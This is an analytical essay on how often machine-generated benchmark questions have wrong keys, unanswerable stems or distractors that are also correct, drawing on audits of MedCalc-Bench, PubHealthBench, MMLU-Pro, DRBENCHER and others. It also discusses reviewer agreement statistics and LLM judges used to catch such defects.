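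The table also undercounts unanswerable questions. For a story in which the mother is never really angry with her eldest daughter, one generated question was "Why did Mom get angry with the eldest daughter?" No passage can answer a question with a false premise, but the reviewers had already rejected this one as badly formed, so it was never checked for an answer.

### Remembered facts and lost qualifications

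Generators sometimes write items based on what they learned in training rather than on the passage. An and colleagues rejected a quiz question about whether an attribute called "arr.rank" gives the number of axes in an array. The lectures never mentioned such an attribute. In NumPy, the Python library that the course used, the attribute for the number of axes is "ndim".

*Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) reports that when a text conflicted with what models had learned in training, longer texts led them to answer from training more often. The models were answering questions, not writing them, so this is only indirect evidence about question generation. If models behave similarly when writing questions, long inputs would encourage answer keys based on training instead of the source, but short chunks are more likely to contain too little information for a good question.

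A key can also be unsupported because it omits a qualification in the source. A passage might say that a drug "may shorten illness in some adults", while the key says that it shortens illness. The key has the right topic and direction of effect, so a quick comparison with the passage may miss the error.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found this tendency in summaries. The study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Even when prompted for accuracy, most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, and DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These figures describe summaries by models from 2025 or earlier, not defect rates for test items. Still, an answer option is usually shorter than a summary and has even less room for qualifiers such as "may"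 and "in some adults".

One question in the data science quizzes dropped a qualification from the lecture. The lecture described a suggested order of steps for using Scikit-Learn, a machine-learning library, but the generated question asked for "the correct order of steps", implying that there was only one, which the lecture did not claim. An and colleagues classify this as an incorrect assumption. The harm to the score may be small, because a student who remembers the lecture can still find the intended option.

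### When a program calculates the key

The array question shows that generators can get a simple operation wrong. Builders can reduce that risk by doing the calculation with a program, but the program still needs the right inputs and formula, and someone has to decide whether the calculation makes sense.

MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of this kind, presents a note about a patient and asks for one of 55 medical scores or measurements. GPT-3.5 matched notes from published case reports to suitable questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from each note, and human-written scripts turned those values into answer keys.

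Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited the 1,047 test items in the benchmark's original release. First they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each item's note, question, extracted values and key, and had it check the key five times. The key failed at least four of the five checks in 279 items (26.6%).

Next they had Gemini calculate the answers from scratch, again five times, with web search and a tool for running code but without the original key. The runs agreed well enough to produce a new answer for 887 items. For 220 of these, the new answer differed from the old key by more than 5%. For another 66, the new answer was that the score could not be determined from the note. These 286 items make up 27.3% of the test set.

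The two estimates are close, but they come from the same model, which could misinterpret a scoring rule the same way both times. Ye and colleagues therefore had three physicians work out the answers to 50 of the items with the largest disagreements. The physicians' answers matched the new ones in 37 cases and the original keys in 10. Because of how the 50 items were chosen, these figures do not describe the benchmark as a whole. They suggest that most of the suspected errors are real and that some of the suspected keys are fine. But the 27.3% excludes any errors among the 160 items on which the Gemini runs disagreed.

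Ye and colleagues found three main types of error: wrong values taken from the note, wrong rules in the scripts, and questions that the note cannot answer. One item combines a wrong value with an unanswerable question. It asks for a patient's anion gap, a measure of acids in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The uncorrected gap is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, and the usual correction adds 2.5 for every gram per decilitre by which albumin falls short of 4. The note gives no albumin level. GPT-4 apparently used the haemoglobin level of 17.1 instead, and the script calculated

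(136 − 101 − 5) + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = 30 − 32.75 = −2.75.

The answer key, −2.75, depends on an albumin level of 17.1, which is physically impossible. A test-taker who points out that the albumin level is missing gets no credit, and neither does one who assumes a normal level of 4 and answers 30.

In another item, the note has all the numbers, but the calculation does not suit the patient. High blood sugar draws water into the blood and dilutes its sodium, and doctors use a formula to correct for this. The question asks for the corrected sodium of a woman whose blood sugar was dangerously low. She has no such dilution to correct, but the formula still returns a number. Under the usual versions, that number would be within 2 units of her measured sodium, 141. The benchmark accepts answers within 5% of the key, so a model would probably get the point for reporting the measured value, but would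 not get it for explaining why the question makes no sense. Ye and colleagues propose keeping such items and changing the key to "not available".

The physicians also noticed that many notes cover weeks of a patient's care, but the question does not specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. The score could differ between these times, and the key reflects only one of them.

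Errors in the scripts do more damage than a single misread value because they affect every item that uses the same rule. One script counted a value twice when adding up the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, checked the code for all 55 calculators and reports more than 20 errors. A script for an index of chronic illnesses contained the typo "liver_diease" for "liver_disease", so patients with liver disease got no points for it and their scores were too low. People made this mistake, so GPT-4 is not responsible for every bad key in MedCalc-Bench.

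Later releases of the benchmark corrected some keys, but problems remained. Krohn-Grimberghe ran a mid-sized model on the 1,100 test items of the MedCalc-Bench Verified release. It failed 198, which he then gave to a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking. The stronger model failed 58 of those. A manual review, which drew on the stronger model's own assessment of its answers, attributed 19 of the 58 failures to faulty keys or scoring and found another 10 too ambiguous to decide.

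Some of the formulas have also changed since the scripts or their sources were written. To compare opioids, doctors convert each dose into an equivalent amount of morphine. Under 2016 guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the multiplier for methadone was 12 at doses above 60 mg a day. The agency's 2022 guideline uses 4.7. A methadone dose of 80 mg a day therefore converts to 960 mg of morphine under the old guideline and 376 mg under the new one. Some US states still publish the older figures, so neither number is simply wrong, and the question has a single answer only if it specifies the guideline.

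## Why are options marked wrong often also right?

The methadone conversion would make a risky multiple-choice question. If the key is 376 mg, a generator could easily pick 960 mg, the result under the older guideline, as a believable wrong answer. A test-taker who learned that guideline would choose 960 mg and lose the point. Both answers have a source, so the distractor is defensible. Most of the invalid items that reviewers found in PubHealthBench also had a defensible distractor.

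### Tempting but wrong

A distractor must be wrong but plausible, because test-takers can rule out an absurd option without knowing anything about the subject. These requirements conflict because an option is more plausible when it stays on topic, resembles the key and contains something true, and a second correct answer fits that description better than any wrong one. A generator prompted to write harder distractors will therefore sometimes write a correct answer instead.

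Choosing the most tempting distractors adds to the problem. Suppose a generator writes 30 candidate distractors for an item, and one of them happens to be right. A builder who picks three at random has a 10% chance of including it, but one who picks the three most tempting will almost always include it.

The distractors in HellaSwag, a 2019 test of everyday reasoning, were selected in roughly this way. A model wrote false endings for short descriptions, and the test kept the ones that a classifier struggled to tell from the real ending. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models as judges to check benchmarks against 19 rules for writing test questions. The judges flagged 18% of HellaSwag items as having more than one right answer, compared with 4% in GoldenSwag, a later version that leaves out many faulty items. Ten models averaged 78% accuracy on HellaSwag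 and 84% on GoldenSwag. GoldenSwag also leaves out items with other faults, so second right answers probably explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

Training a generator can sometimes make its distractors both more tempting and more clearly wrong. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B to write distractors and compared it with the untrained version on 700 questions. Human raters scored the distractors from 1 to 5 on several qualities. In mathematics, training raised the average score for tempting test-takers from 4.18 to 4.98 and for being clearly wrong from 4.47 to 5.00. In translation, the distractors became slightly more tempting (3.87 to 3.99) but less clearly wrong (4.70 to 4.51).

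### How a distractor can be right

The examples below are invented, and most use the earlier passage about drug X, in which the average length of illness fell from 12 days to 8.

| Form | Stem | Key | Distractor that is also right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the key | By how much did average illness fall? | 4 days | From 12 days to 8 |
| More general statement | By how much did average illness fall? | 4 days | More than 3 days |
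| More specific statement | Who took part in the trial? | Adults | 240 adults |
| Other units | By how much did average illness fall? | 4 days | 96 hours |
| Other convention | How many days does an illness from 1 to 5 March last? | 4 | 5, counting both the first day and the last |
| Separate true answer | What does the passage report about the trial? | It gave drug X to 240 adults | Average illness fell to 8 days |

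A program can easily reject a distractor that copies the key exactly, but that check would catch none of these. Whether a more general statement counts as wrong is also a matter of judgement. If the key is "4 days", many teachers would accept "more than 3 days" as a distractor because the key is more informative, and test-takers often know to choose the most precise option. The item is safer if the stem asks for the exact number.

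When a question has many possible answers, it is hard to avoid distractors that give a different correct answer. One of Byun and Choi's examples asks for a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do her assignment. The key is that she made up an excuse, but the distractors include "She did not turn in her homework" and "She got in trouble", which are at least as likely. Another task is to write a sentence that is not in English. The key is a sentence in Finnish, but several distractors are also in Finnish and so satisfy the instruction.

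The human ratings follow the same pattern. Raters gave D-GEN's distractors an average of 5.00 for being clearly wrong in mathematics, where an equation usually has one solution, but only 3.76 in commonsense reasoning. Questions about causes and effects accounted for 14 of the 22 poor distractors in that category. Byun and Choi relied mainly on human raters because when they tried GPT-4o as a judge, it sometimes marked distractors down for being incorrect.

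People also write questions with more than one right option. Balepur and colleagues give an example from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark written by paid online workers. The question asks where you could get something made of wool that cannot be worn, and the options include both a fabric store and a clothing factory.

### More options, more chances

Each additional distractor is another chance for a second right answer. If each one has a probability *p* of being defensible, and they are independent of one another, an item with *n* distractors has at least one defensible distractor with probability

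1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If each distractor has an independent 2% chance of also being correct, an item with three distractors has a 1 − 0.98<sup>3</sup> = 5.9% chance of containing at least one that is correct. With nine distractors, the chance is 1 − 0.98<sup>9</sup> = 16.6%.

| Chance per distractor | 3 distractors | 6 distractors | 9 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
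| 2% | 5.9% | 11.4% | 16.6% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 37.0% |

Independence is only an approximation, because all the distractors in an item share a stem. A vague stem can make several of them defensible at once, which concentrates the faults in fewer items. At one extreme, an item's distractors are either all defensible or all wrong, and a 2% rate per distractor affects 2% of items, however many options they have. At the other extreme, no item has more than one defensible distractor, and the same rate affects 6% of items with three distractors and 18% of those with nine.

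The chance that a given distractor is right may also change as the list grows. A generator is likely to use the obvious wrong answers first, so by the ninth distractor it may have little left except options that are far-fetched or nearly right.

MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of MMLU, is a large-scale example. It raises the number of options per item from four to as many as ten, with a language model writing the additional distractors. Balepur and colleagues' judges found that a supposedly wrong option was correct in 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items. They also found implausible distractors in 7% of MMLU items and 17% of MMLU-Pro items.

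One MMLU-Pro item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the model-written distractors, "does not change", means the same thing. Models split between the two. The ten models' average accuracy was 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. The builders wanted accuracy to drop, but items like this one lower it without testing anything harder.

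Having more distractors per item could account for both increases, so they do not show that the model-written distractors are worse than the original ones. If 10% of items with three distractors have a second right answer, the formula gives a rate of about 3.5% per distractor. At that rate, 27% of items with nine distractors would have one, more than the judges found. The same calculation for implausible distractors gives a rise from 7% to about 20%, compared with the 17% the judges found. The calculation is rough, partly because MMLU-Pro dropped some of MMLU's questions and took others from elsewhere, and because some of its items have fewer than ten options.

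Language models produced all these counts. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked for a single best answer, and GPT-5 checked whether the distractors were plausible. Such judges agree with human reviewers only moderately. Some of the increase may be false alarms, because a judge that occasionally mistakes a wrong option for a right one has more chances to do so when an item has ten options. But the judges were instructed to pass borderline cases, which would lower the counts.

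### Scoring and revising the distractors

Benchmark builders can check for second right answers while writing the distractors. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoConverter, which turns open-ended questions about images into multiple-choice items. The stems and keys come from existing datasets, and GPT-4o adds three distractors.

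The system first tries to make the distractors difficult. GPT-4o proposes candidates based on five kinds of error, including misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image and reasoning badly. It then reviews and improves them and selects the hardest. Next, a checker, also GPT-4o, compares the distractors with the key and scores the item from 1 to 5, where 5 means high confidence that the item has exactly one right answer. If the score is below 4, GPT-4o revises the distractors using the checker's comments and the checker scores them again, for up to three rounds of revision.

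To test the checker, Zhang and colleagues had people assess 2,400 questions:

| Checker's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions that people judged correct | 51% | 51% | 63% | 84% | 95% |

The scores are informative, but a low score is only weak evidence of a fault. About half of the items scored 1 or 2 were fine, so discarding them all would lose many good questions. Revising them is a sensible alternative, because a sound item can still be sound after revision. But the passing score is fairly lenient, since 16% of the items that scored 4 were faulty. (The paper's introduction gives an error rate of 3% for items with the top score, but these figures imply 5%.) Revised items may also be faulty more often than their scores indicate, because GPT-4o rewrote them specifically to satisfy the checker.

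Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the system, using questions from MMMU, a set of college-level problems with images. With the full system, four models answered 40.7% of the items correctly on average, and the checker's mean score was 4.69. Without the revision step, accuracy fell to 37.8% and the mean score to 4.28. The lower checker score suggests that some unrevised items were harder because they had more than one right answer, so lower accuracy alone doesn't show that they made a better test.

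The full system also did slightly better than MMMU's original human-written distractors, which had a mean score of 4.59 and with which the models reached 41.8% accuracy. But the comparison favours AutoConverter, because it revises its distractors until the same checker accepts them. Zhang and colleagues used the system to build VMCBench, a benchmark of 9,018 questions, and had people verify the items about which the checker was uncertain.

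### Calculating the distractors

When the answer is a number, a program can produce distractors that are certain to differ from the key. *Backtrader-Bench* (Zhao and Raissi, 2026) tests whether models can simulate a trading strategy on past share prices and report the result. For one set of questions, people designed 33 templates with help from an AI coding tool. A program runs the simulation to get the key, then multiplies it by random factors between roughly 0.7 and 1.3 to produce the distractors. In 20,000 simulated items, the distractors differed from the key by 7% to 33%, with an average of 20%. These gaps are too large for rounding differences to matter, but small enough that a test-taker can't identify the key by rough size alone.

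A second set contains questions that GPT-5.5 wrote, each with a program that calculates the answer. To get distractors, the system runs the same program with different inputs, such as another company's shares, other dates or another commission rate. Each distractor is the right answer to a slightly different question. If these runs give too few distinct values, the system makes more distractors by changing the correct answer by 10% or 20%.

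This avoids most of the forms in the table, because two different dollar amounts can't be paraphrases of each other or the same quantity in different units. But the method depends on a precise stem. If the stem doesn't give the commission rate, and a distractor comes from a run in which only that rate changed, the distractor is right under another reading of the question. The automatic check for "well-posed" questions wouldn't detect this, because it only confirms that the stem and options aren't blank, that the program ran without errors and that exactly one letter is the key. Of 100 attempts, 98 passed the check.

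A later step gives more protection, because GPT-5.4 had to answer each question correctly by writing and running its own code. All 38 questions that Zhao and Raissi kept passed this check. A solver that read the stem differently would probably get a different number, although with four options it could still pick the keyed answer by luck.

Distractors that are certainly wrong can also be too easy to rule out. In one published example from the template set, the test-taker must identify the number of shares, price and date of the first purchase in a simulation that starts with $50,000. The key is 668 shares at $71.67 in April 2020, which cost about $47,900. The three distractors describe later purchases that would cost between about $70,900 and $84,700, more than the starting cash. A test-taker can find the answer without running the simulation, either by picking the earliest date or by multiplying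 shares by price.

Random factors also produce numbers that don't correspond to any mistake, so a test-taker who forgets to subtract the commission will usually get a result that isn't among the options and know something went wrong. A distractor calculated without the commission would catch that mistake, but it would also be the right answer for anyone who reads the question as asking for profit before costs.

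### Physicians' review of added options

Most questions don't have numerical answers, so checking the distractors requires someone who knows the subject. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) built *MedXpertQA* from medical exam questions written by people, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to reword the stems and add options. For the text-only questions, they first removed distractors that few human test-takers had chosen, keeping the key and at least two distractors, and then had the models add new ones until each question had ten options. Models may have written up to seven of those ten.

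Licensed physicians then reviewed every item. The problem they recorded most often in the text-only questions was "inapplicable options", which affected 399 of the 2,578 questions under review, or about 15%. Judging by the reviewers' guidelines, an inapplicable option doesn't fit the question. The guidelines give two examples: an option that mentions "Image 5" when the question has four images, and an unrelated option in a question that asks for a time period. Most of the 399 were therefore probably closer to implausible distractors than to second right answers. The reviewers corrected most of the faulty questions they found and deleted the rest.

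Under the guidelines, reviewers must check that the added options suit the context, use professional language, have a scientific basis and don't repeat one another. The guidelines don't explicitly require reviewers to confirm that each added option is wrong. They even require options to be "accurate", which is odd for a distractor. Physicians would presumably notice an obvious second right answer anyway, but the published error counts have no category for it.

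At least one of the paper's example questions seems to have this defect. It asks for the main movement of the lower neck segments, and its ten options include both "sidebending" and "lateral flexion", two names for the same movement. Osteopathic textbooks teach that this is the main movement, so one of the two is probably the key and the other is equally right. If neither were the key, test-takers who know that only one option can be correct could rule out both, which would be a different weakness.

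Another question describes a 69-year-old man who sleeps less than he used to and wakes less refreshed, and the task is to choose the bodily change he would most likely show. The key is decreased melatonin, but a model chose decreased growth hormone. Zuo and colleagues classify this as a lack of medical knowledge, explaining that melatonin accounts more directly for not feeling rested, but they acknowledge that both changes are associated with ageing. Their explanation would support the key if the question were about the most likely cause of his poor sleep. But the question is only about which change a doctor would expect to find, and decreased growth hormone is a reasonable answer to that.

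## How common are these defects?

Published defect rates for machine-generated questions range from about 4% to more than 40%. Much of the difference comes from when the builders counted defects. Rates for raw drafts depend only on the generator and its instructions, while rates for released benchmarks also depend on later filtering and repairs.

The figures also come from very different kinds of test. For *DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned search queries about disasters into multiple-choice questions, each based on a relevant passage. For *TSNBench* (Debnath, Bujosa and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote multiple-choice questions about time-sensitive networking, a set of standards for delivering data over Ethernet within a guaranteed time. Questions in *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) require the test-taker to identify something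 from clues, look up its properties and calculate a number. For *SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), models generated 200 long reports full of charts, then wrote questions about them.

| Benchmark | Type of item | Stage | Checker | Items checked | Rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisastQA | Multiple choice | Raw drafts | Expert annotators | Not stated | 15–20%; 10–15%; 25–35% | Factual errors; ambiguous wording; distractors that are too easy |
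| TSNBench | Multiple choice | Raw drafts | Five experts | 1,326 | 29% removed, 14% revised | Errors, unclear wording, dependence on one paper, irrelevance, duplicates |
| DRBENCHER | Research and calculation | After automatic filters | Seven annotators, then the first author | 354 | 24% | Wrong or outdated data, false clues, ambiguous descriptions |
| PubHealthBench | Multiple choice | After an automatic filter | Staff of the health agency | 800 | 5.5% | Unanswerable questions, wrong keys, distractors as good as the key |
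| SynthDocBench | Open questions on long reports | After automatic filters | Two of the authors | 100 | 4% | Unanswerable or unclear questions, wrong keys |
| ArXivQA | Questions on figures | Released | Li and colleagues | 100 | 37% | Any error in the question or answer, or no need for the figure |
| DisastQA | Multiple choice | After human repair | Experts answering the items | 1,000 | 4.6% | Expert's answer differs from the key |

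An average of these rates would mean little, because each team had its own definition of a fault.

### Raw drafts

Chen and colleagues' figures are approximate and come from the logs of the people who corrected the drafts. The first two figures cover factual errors and ambiguous wording, which are close to the defects described so far. Together, these affected 25% to 35% of drafts if no draft had both, but the total could be as low as 15% if they tended to occur in the same drafts.

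The figure for distractors is less useful here because it counts distractors that are too easy to rule out, not those that could be defended as correct. The paper gives it as about 25% of multiple-choice drafts in the text but 35% in the breakdown of draft problems. An item with three absurd options and a correct key is a poor test, but it can meet all four conditions of validity.

One draft question asked how to handle "a medical test device" without naming it, and the annotators changed it to name a particular hepatitis A test. But the corrected question's answer key is to ensure ventilation and wear protective equipment, and the passage printed with it mentions neither. The passage may be an extract from a document that does support the key. The distractors include storing the device in direct sunlight and throwing it out with the regular trash, so most people could pick the key without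 reading the passage.

That weakens the check on the finished benchmark, in which experts answered 1,000 sampled items and matched the key on 954. An expert may choose the keyed answer only because the other options are implausible, even if the passage doesn't support the key. The 46 mismatches are also hard to interpret, since some may be the experts' mistakes.

Debnath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B write 1,326 questions from 83 research papers. Five specialists in the field then removed 387, revised 185 and accepted the other 754 (57%) as written.

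Not all of the removed questions were defective in the sense used here. The reviewers had to reject questions that were wrong, misleading, incomplete or "too paper-dependent", which covers most of the faults in the earlier sections, but they also had to reject irrelevant questions and duplicates. Duplicates were probably common, because the papers deal with the same few mechanisms and each paper went to a single model that had no access to the other models' questions. However, some of the 185 revised questions may have had serious faults that the reviewers were able to repair. The share of drafts with a validity defect could therefore be well below 29% or somewhat above it.

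Expert review also misses some defects. One published question asks what fundamental challenge makes a certain traffic-scheduling mechanism complex to implement. The keyed answer is that computing the schedule is NP-hard, meaning no known fast method works in every case. One distractor is the need to synchronize every device to a common clock. The mechanism does need this, and synchronization is difficult in practice, so the distractor is at least arguably defensible.

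### After automatic filtering

The audit of PubHealthBench is the most informative, because the reviewers checked a random sample of 800 items from a released benchmark and published their instructions. Harris and colleagues estimate that 5.5% of the benchmark's items are ambiguous or invalid, with a 95% interval of 4.1% to 7.3%, or roughly 330 to 590 of all 8,090 items. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes.

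Under the written instructions, an item is invalid if the key is "clearly a less accurate answer" than a distractor. The instructions don't mention ties, where a distractor is as good as the key, though these are the most common fault. The reviewers evidently counted ties anyway, but with that wording one reviewer could reject an item that another would pass.

The "acceptable" grade covered items with missing context, unexplained acronyms, or answer keys that left out part of the guidance. A stricter team would have rejected some of these items. Pairs of reviewers judged the first 150 items and settled disagreements as a group, but only one reviewer judged each of the other 650.

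Most of the invalid items remain partly usable, since a model choosing at random between two good answers will still pick the key about half the time. Harris and colleagues therefore estimate that the highest expected score is about 97%.

The rate for DRBENCHER is more than four times as high. Its pipeline starts from an entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a program calculates the answer from recorded values such as a mountain's height. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then turns other facts about the entry into clues and writes the question. Automatic checks remove questions that give away the name or the answer, and questions that look ambiguous. Of the 354 that remained, reviewers found 86 faulty:

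| Fault | Items |
|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated data | 30 |
| Clues that are ambiguous or fit more than one thing | 24 |
| Facts that the model invented or overstated | 19 |
| Wrong person, place or thing identified | 9 |
| A fact about one thing attached to another | 4 |

The defect rate depends heavily on the subject. It was 14% for geophysical questions and 34% for financial ones, where company figures change every quarter. Outdated or wrong data accounted for 22 of the 35 faulty financial questions. Excluding such cases lowers the overall rate from 24% to 16%.

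The errors in the clues are often small. For example, Wikidata records that certain compounds occur in certain organisms, and the model wrote that the organisms produce them. Another question is about the Nufenen Pass, which lies in the Lepontine Alps. Those mountains border the Uri Alps, but the model wrote that the pass does. A test-taker could still identify the pass from the other clues and calculate the right number, so some of the 86 items would still produce a correct score. An outdated figure does more harm, because a test-taker who finds the current one will usually give an answer that doesn't match the key.

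DRBENCHER's difficulty filter probably also raises the defect rate. It removes questions that gpt-oss-120b can answer, with or without a browser and other tools. The model will rarely match a wrong key, so the filter tends to remove sound items and keep those with wrong keys. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, and a filter removes half of the sound ones and none of the faulty ones, the share of faulty items rises from 10% to 18%.

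SynthDocBench's defect rate is probably low because its pipeline stores the numbers behind every chart it draws, so a program can recalculate any key that is a single number. That check removed fewer than 2% of the chart-reading questions. Two authors then reviewed 100 sampled questions of all types and rejected four because each referred to something the report didn't identify clearly enough.

Four faults in a sample of 100 questions give only a rough estimate of the defect rate. The method Harris and colleagues used for their interval gives a range of 1.6% to 9.8%, so SynthDocBench's defect rate may be no lower than PubHealthBench's. Verma and colleagues removed the four questions, but nearly 1,700 others were outside the sample, and at the same rate almost 70 of those would have a similar fault.

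Programming tasks need a separate definition of a defect. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 3,920 such tasks for *AutoCodeBench*. A model first wrote a solution and some test inputs, a program ran the solution to get the outputs, and the model then wrote a problem to fit. The tests replace the answer key, since a test-taker's program must pass them. Running the solution ensures that the tests agree with it, but the written problem may still omit something the tests require. Models often left out the name of the function that the tests would call, which a programmer cannot guess.

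A second model, DeepSeek-R1, compared each problem with its tests to catch such cases. It looked for mismatched names, results that depend on chance, and tests of requirements that the problem never states, among other things. A defect rate for these tasks would mostly reflect such mismatches, so it would not be comparable with the rates for multiple-choice questions. For instance, a code task has no distractors, so it cannot have the most common fault in PubHealthBench.

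### How far reviewers agree

All of these rates depend on human judgement, and reviewers often disagree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two reviewers give the same label, but this can look high even when they agree on very few of the faults. Here is an invented example with 100 items:

| | Second reviewer: valid | Second reviewer: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: valid | 70 | 10 |
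| First reviewer: invalid | 10 | 10 |

The reviewers agree on 80 items. But each of them calls 80% of the items valid, so they would often agree even if they assigned the labels at random. Both would say "valid" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and "invalid" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to full agreement the reviewers cover:

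κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this example, each reviewer would report a defect rate of 20%, but only 10% of the items are invalid according to both, and 30% according to at least one. The team could report 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on how it settles disagreements.

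The two experts who reviewed 150 early PubHealthBench drafts similarly had 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.39. They had five labels, so some of their disagreements may have been about the type of fault rather than whether there was one. These figures don't directly measure the reliability of the 5.5% from the later audit, for which Harris and colleagues give no kappa. The reviewers in that audit used simpler grades and discussed their first 150 items together, which probably helped them agree.

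Agreement on DRBENCHER was no better. Two annotators judged each of 159 items and agreed on 76%. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.30, well below the minimum of 0.667 suggested by its inventor. The first author therefore reviewed all the annotations and made the final decisions, so the 24% rests largely on one person's judgement.

Lee and colleagues attribute the low alpha partly to faults being fairly rare. When most items are valid, chance agreement is high, so a few borderline cases can lower the score considerably. SynthDocBench is a better example of this effect. Its two reviewers had a kappa of 0.81, but with only about four faults in 100 items, that score would correspond to one or two disagreements, and a few more would have resulted in a poor score.

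In DRBENCHER, the annotators disagreed on 38 of the 159 items, which is about as many as would be faulty at a defect rate of 24%. A few borderline cases can't account for that many disagreements. Most were about whether a clue was misleading or a description ambiguous, so the counts for those faults are the least certain. Only about one in ten involved outdated data, which a reviewer can look up.

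### Do better generators help?

Harris and colleagues' automatic filter flagged 44% of a sample of early drafts but only about 8% of the final ones. In between, the team replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.3 as the generator and improved the prompt, and either change could explain the drop. Separating their effects would require running both models with both prompts.

The drop in real defects was also smaller than these figures suggest. Human reviewers put the true defect rate in the early sample at about 16%, so at most 16 of every 44 flags can have been right. The audit gives a rough range for the final drafts. About 92% of them passed the filter, and about 5.5% of those were still faulty, or 5% of all the drafts. If the remaining 8%, which the filter flagged, were all faulty too, the total would be 13%. The true rate therefore fell from about 16% to between 5% and 13%, and part of that drop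 may be because the reviewers switched to a different grading scheme.

Comparisons between generators on the same task are more direct. BenchBench's rejection rates range from 3.5% to 14.1% depending on the generator, which suggests that the choice of model matters. TSNBench could provide similar evidence, because it gave three generators the same prompt and alternated them across the papers, but Debnath and colleagues report only combined totals.

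The generators named in these audits date from 2025 or earlier. Models released in 2026 are much stronger and probably make fewer factual mistakes when working from a clear passage. But a stronger model can't correct an outdated database, and wrong or outdated data alone made 8% of DRBENCHER's questions faulty. Builders may also use stronger models to write harder questions with more tempting distractors, which would bring back some of the risk. Even when GPT-5 generated the statements, ClaimDB's strict panel of judges discarded about 14% of them.

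## Can a language model find defects by reading the question?

A model checked all 15,666 of PubHealthBench's draft questions, and human reviewers then read 800 of the published ones. Most benchmark builders divide the work similarly, because people can't read every question. A model can check a question by applying a list of rules, comparing the answer key with the source passage, or trying to answer the question. Each method catches some defects, misses nearly all of certain others, and also rejects some sound questions.

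### Applying a rubric

In a rubric check, the judge gets the stem, the options, the key and a written rule, and decides whether the item breaks the rule. Balepur and colleagues built part of BenchMarker this way, using 19 rules from a 2006 study of nursing exams. The prompt for each rule contains its name, a definition, three items that break it and three that don't. The judge returns a pass or a fail, a confidence score from 1 to 10 and a short explanation, and it has to pass the item if it is unsure. Checking one item against all 19 rules takes 19 prompts and costs about 2 cents in total with Gemini 2.5 Flash, or 10 to 15 cents with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

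Many of the rules are about style. Numerical options should be in ascending order, the stem should not have a blank to fill in, and "none of the above" should not be an option. An item that lists 18 cm, 22 cm, 20 cm and 30 cm breaks the rule on order, but it can still have exactly one right answer. Other rules make guessing harder, such as not repeating words from the stem in the key. Only a few, mainly those on clear wording, a focused stem and a single best answer, are close to the conditions for a valid item. No rule requires the key to be correct, so a well-written question with a wrong key could pass all 19.

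The number of broken rules is a poor estimate of the defect rate. Balepur and colleagues estimate that in seven of the 12 benchmarks they audited, more than 90% of items break at least two rules, enough for some education researchers to consider an item unacceptable. HellaSwag's items break 44% of the rules on average, yet the ten models they tested chose the keyed answer 78% of the time, which would be very unlikely if most of the items had no determinable answer.

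### How often the judges were right

To test whether the judges were reliable, Balepur and colleagues compared them with 8,042 human judgments. Of these, 7,542 were about the writing rules, and the other 500 were about whether an item was available online or had options that gave away the answer. For the writing rules, one researcher labelled 3,419 cases from existing benchmarks, and a second relabelled 50 cases per rule, agreeing with the first on at least 85% for every rule. The other 4,123 writing-rule labels came from an earlier study of university exams.

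Of the 23 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the human labels on the writing rules, with a kappa of 0.53 on benchmark items and 0.33 on the student exams. SAQUET, an existing tool, did better on the exams, at 0.48, but its developers had tuned it on them. It reached only 0.28 on benchmark items.

Gemini's raw accuracy of 82% on benchmark items and 86% on the exams gives the opposite impression, but so few exam items were labelled as violations that a judge could reach 93% on the exams by passing every item. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a study of how to audit models with limited human labour, finds that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. It instead uses two rates, which for defects are the share of faulty items the judge catches and the share of sound items it wrongly flags.

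Both rates can be worked out roughly from BenchMarker's published scores:

| Gemini 2.5 Pro on the writing rules | Benchmark items | Student exams |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are violations | 26% | about 7.5% |
| Violations caught | about 67% | about 60% |
| Sound cases wrongly flagged | about 13% | about 12% |
| Flags that are correct | about 65% | about 30% |

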